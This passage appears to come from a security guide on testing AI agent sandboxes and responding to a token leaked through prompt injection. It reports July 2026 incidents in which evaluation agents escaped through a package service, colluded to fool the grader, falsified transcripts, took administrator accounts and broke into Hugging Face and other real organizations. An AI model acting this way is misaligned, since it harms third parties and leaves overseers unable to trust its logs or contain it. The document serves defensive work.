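- A change of policy, even one extra folder or host, calls for all five tests.

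The company's event log already records the harness version, the model and a hash of the settings file for each session. A script can compare these with the last combination that passed the tests and stop the nightly job if any of them differs. The tests also need to run weekly on the 40 laptops, because one of them may have missed an update or lost a component that the sandbox needs.

Another reason for regular runs is that several unrelated changes, made over days or weeks, can together open a gap that none would open alone. OpenAI gives this reason in its technical report on the July incident described below.

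### What clean results prove

Suppose the company shows the refund agent a page with a hidden instruction 25 times, and the agent never obeys. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 25 clean results is (1 − *p*)^25. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the results still allow at 95% confidence. For *n* clean trials, the formula is:

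*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With no failures in 25 trials, the limit is about 11%. With none in 300, it is just under 1%, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials. One failure in 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

A few trials can therefore expose a weakness but can't rule one out. The 25 runs of Anthropic's phishing exercise clearly showed a problem, but 25 runs without a failure wouldn't have shown that the agent was safe. Even a true attack success rate of 1% may be too high, since an agent that reads 1,000 hostile pages a year would follow the instructions on about ten of them.

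The limit also holds only for attacks like those tested, as Johann Rehberger's success against Claude Code's auto mode showed. An adaptive attacker uses earlier attempts to change later ones, so the attempts aren't independent trials. Trials also aren't independent when agents share a cache or saved memory, because one agent's discovery can change what the others do.

Repeating the same test against a fixed boundary adds little, because a rule that blocks `~/canary.txt` once will normally block it every time. The tester learns more by trying different routes to the file, such as a symbolic link, a child process or an MCP server. If any route works, the company needs to fix that gap, even if most attempts were blocked.

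Fixed boundaries also need a configuration check to find routes the tests missed. Someone should list the folders the sandbox mounts, the services it can reach, the operations each credential allows and the identities that can bypass the branch rules. The list should come from the running system, because the settings file shows only what the administrator intended.

### The July 2026 incidents

In July 2026, two AI companies learned that agents had reached the internet from test environments the companies believed were sealed. In both cases, the agents broke into other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations.

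OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet connection. Agents could install software only through Artifactory, the package service where other agents had left notes in May. The agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and used it to reach the internet. They then used credentials that other people had exposed online to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and 13, they compromised parts of its production systems.

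OpenAI had also meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Many had impossible tasks. OpenAI reports that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed were among those 198.

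Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several earlier signs. On June 27, for example, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an evaluation that was using the package service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after an outage, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to the service. The company took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations on July 7.

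Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on July 6. About 35 hours later, an agent got through. Even if those attempts had been independent tests, three blocked attempts would have been consistent with the controls failing up to 63% of the time.

Anthropic's environment had a simpler fault. According to its prompts, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that ran the environment. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's disclosure and found six in which Claude had gained access to real systems, belonging to three organizations.

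In the most serious incident, an invented target company shared its name with a real website. Claude attacked the real company in four runs, extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. In another run, Claude published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems during the hour it was online. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two organizations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed the activity.

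Reading a sample of transcripts would probably have missed this, because a random 1,000 of the 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Sending one outbound request from each environment before the evaluation began would have exposed the open connection. Anthropic says validating every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped.

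The same request would not have been enough at OpenAI. The direct route really was closed, so testers would have had to attack the package service itself. The payments company also gives its agents a package mirror, so it should test whether a sandbox can make the mirror fetch a page from the test server or pass a marker to another sandbox. The mirror should be able to connect only to the registries it copies from, and each job should have its own read-only login.

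The rate of misbehaviour doesn't apply to ordinary deployments, because the companies had asked these agents to attack computer systems and had switched off the safeguards that customers normally get. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production Codex harness and system prompt cut the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure to less than 1% of the baseline. OpenAI measured this itself, on the same kind of evaluation.

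Some of the conditions do occur in everyday work. The first warning sign in OpenAI's account came from an agent that could not open the files linked to its spreadsheet task. A refund agent with a missing package is in a similar position, so its instructions should give it an acceptable way to stop and report the problem. Describing a boundary that doesn't exist is also dangerous. In Anthropic's case, Claude treated real systems as part of an exercise partly because of a false statement in its prompt that nothing real was within reach. Repository notes that wrongly describe a live database as a test copy could mislead a coding agent in the same way.

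The incidents also limit how far investigators should trust a transcript. METR found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, all on a small scale, by running a different command from the one the transcript showed. This figure is an estimate because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it says are often unreliable. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each group used. The payments company should compare any important transcript with the broker's and proxy's records, which the agent can't rewrite.

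### What published guidance requires

An auditor may want to test against an outside standard. Existing guidance varies in how much proof it requires, and none of it replaces the five tests.

The Australian guidance is a joint publication with five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States, according to CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency. The guidance recommends *red teaming*, in which testers play the attacker, along with readable logs of tool use and rehearsed incident procedures. It sets no pass marks, so two companies could follow it with very different levels of rigour.

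The US standards agency NIST publishes SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls, and is adapting it to AI through sets of selected controls called overlays. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, renamed in October 2026 after an executive order changed the government's terminology, lists single agents and groups of agents as proposed use cases. But the outline it offers for download covers predictive AI, so a vendor that claims to comply with NIST's agent overlay should explain which document it means.

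The *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security standards, comes closest to an acceptance test. It lists requirements that a tester should be able to verify. According to its preface, OWASP left out subjective and aspirational advice so that testing, inspection or an audit can settle whether a system conforms. The assurance firm LRQA counts 12 chapters in version 1.0, including ones on agents, MCP and monitoring.

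The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists the documents that auditors of AI applications should request. It tells them to check whether a general assurance report, such as SOC 2, covered risks specific to AI, and to look for records of attack tests by independent specialists.

| Guidance | Tests or evidence | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Six national agencies | Evaluations after changes, red teaming, tool logs, rehearsed incident response | Pass marks and number of trials |
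| NIST overlays | No agent overlay yet; the general control catalogue applies | Adapting the controls to agents |
| OWASP AISVS | A result for each requirement, through testing, inspection or audit | Test data and set-up |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Assurance reports, audit trails, independent attack tests, an audit at least every 12 months | Checks between audits |

The payments company could use OWASP's list to find controls it has missed, and the alliance's list to prepare for an audit. A yearly audit alone is too infrequent for a coding agent that may change version several times a month. The stored results of the five tests would show the auditor what happened between visits.

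### Responding to a leaked token

Suppose a developer can't get the broker to work and saves a code-host token in a settings file inside the repository folder. The token lasts 30 days and lets its holder read one repository and push to one working branch. At 10:05 on a Tuesday, the refund agent reads a compromised page on the card network's documentation site. A hidden instruction on the page leads the agent to request another page on that site, with the token in the URL.

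At 14:20 the following Monday, the code host reports that someone at an unfamiliar address has tried to push to the main branch with the token. The branch rule refused the push, but a stranger still holds a working credential. The company should respond in this order:

1. *Stop the agent.* The on-call engineer ends every session that uses the refund agent's identity and pauses the nightly job. A running agent could otherwise obtain a new credential from the broker after the company cancels the old one. He ends the processes from outside the session, because an agent under an attacker's influence may ignore a typed request to stop.

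2. *Cut its connections.* A process that the agent started may outlive the harness. The engineer closes the laptop sandbox's route through the proxy and removes the documentation site from everyone's allowlist. The laptop stays switched on, since shutting it down would erase evidence in its memory.

3. *Revoke credentials.* At 14:30, an administrator cancels the token at the code host, then tries to use it and confirms that the host refuses. The company also replaces every other secret the session could read and looks for any access the attacker created for himself. When OpenAI contained its incident, it removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had made.

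4. *Preserve the records.* The laptop's seven-day cleanup could delete the transcript on Tuesday morning. The security team copies it to the evidence store under the incident exception, together with the subagents' transcripts and the logs of the proxy, the broker and the code host. The proxy's log leaves out the part of an address after the question mark, so the transcript may be the only proof that the token left that way.

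5. *Inspect changes and stored state.* The attacker could use the token for up to six days, four hours and 25 minutes. The team lists every use in the code host's log and reads every commit on the working branch from that period, especially changes to build files. It also checks saved memory, project settings, hooks and caches for instructions or keys that a later session might load.

6. *Rebuild.* The developer gets a new sandbox, empty caches and a fresh clone that starts from a reviewed commit. Copying back the old agent folder could bring the attack with it. The team also repairs the broker connection, because the next developer who finds it broken may save another token in a file.

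7. *Retest.* The old token should still fail, and all five marker tests should pass. The team then sends a harmless marker along the same route as the token, and along similar ones, before the agent returns to work.

The attacker has his own copy of the token, so the first two steps don't stop him. If two people are available, one should cancel the token while the other stops the agent. An engineer working alone should still be able to finish the first three steps in ten minutes.

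OpenAI's experience shows why the later steps matter. On July 19, agents in a separate evaluation found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service. They used these to make themselves administrators again without permission.

Good records can also connect two investigations. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described the intrusion on July 16 without naming the model behind it. Four days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among its preserved files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. The payments company can match credentials in the same way because its logs record each credential's ID. According to The Decoder, METR says that independent investigators need complete transcripts or environments.

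Investigators may need AI to analyse the logs. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial models it tried first refused because the logs contained real attack commands. It switched to a model it could run on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. The payments company should choose and test such a model before it needs one. The model should have no tools while it reads the evidence, because the transcript still contains the malicious instruction that the first agent followed.

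While the technical work continues, a lawyer should decide whom the company has to tell. If the repository contained any shopper's personal data and the GDPR applies, the company normally has 72 hours from learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Anthropic began its review and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, then notified the affected organizations on July 27.

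Somebody must have the authority to stop an agent before the facts are clear. Under OpenAI's new rule, responders should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The payments company can be stricter, because pausing the refund agent only slows work for a few hours. Its on-call engineer should be able to pause any agent without asking a manager.

The company should practise the whole sequence every quarter with a decoy token. The most useful measurement is the time from the first alert until the code host refuses the token. Some drills should start on a weekend, when the person who knows how to cancel the token may be away.
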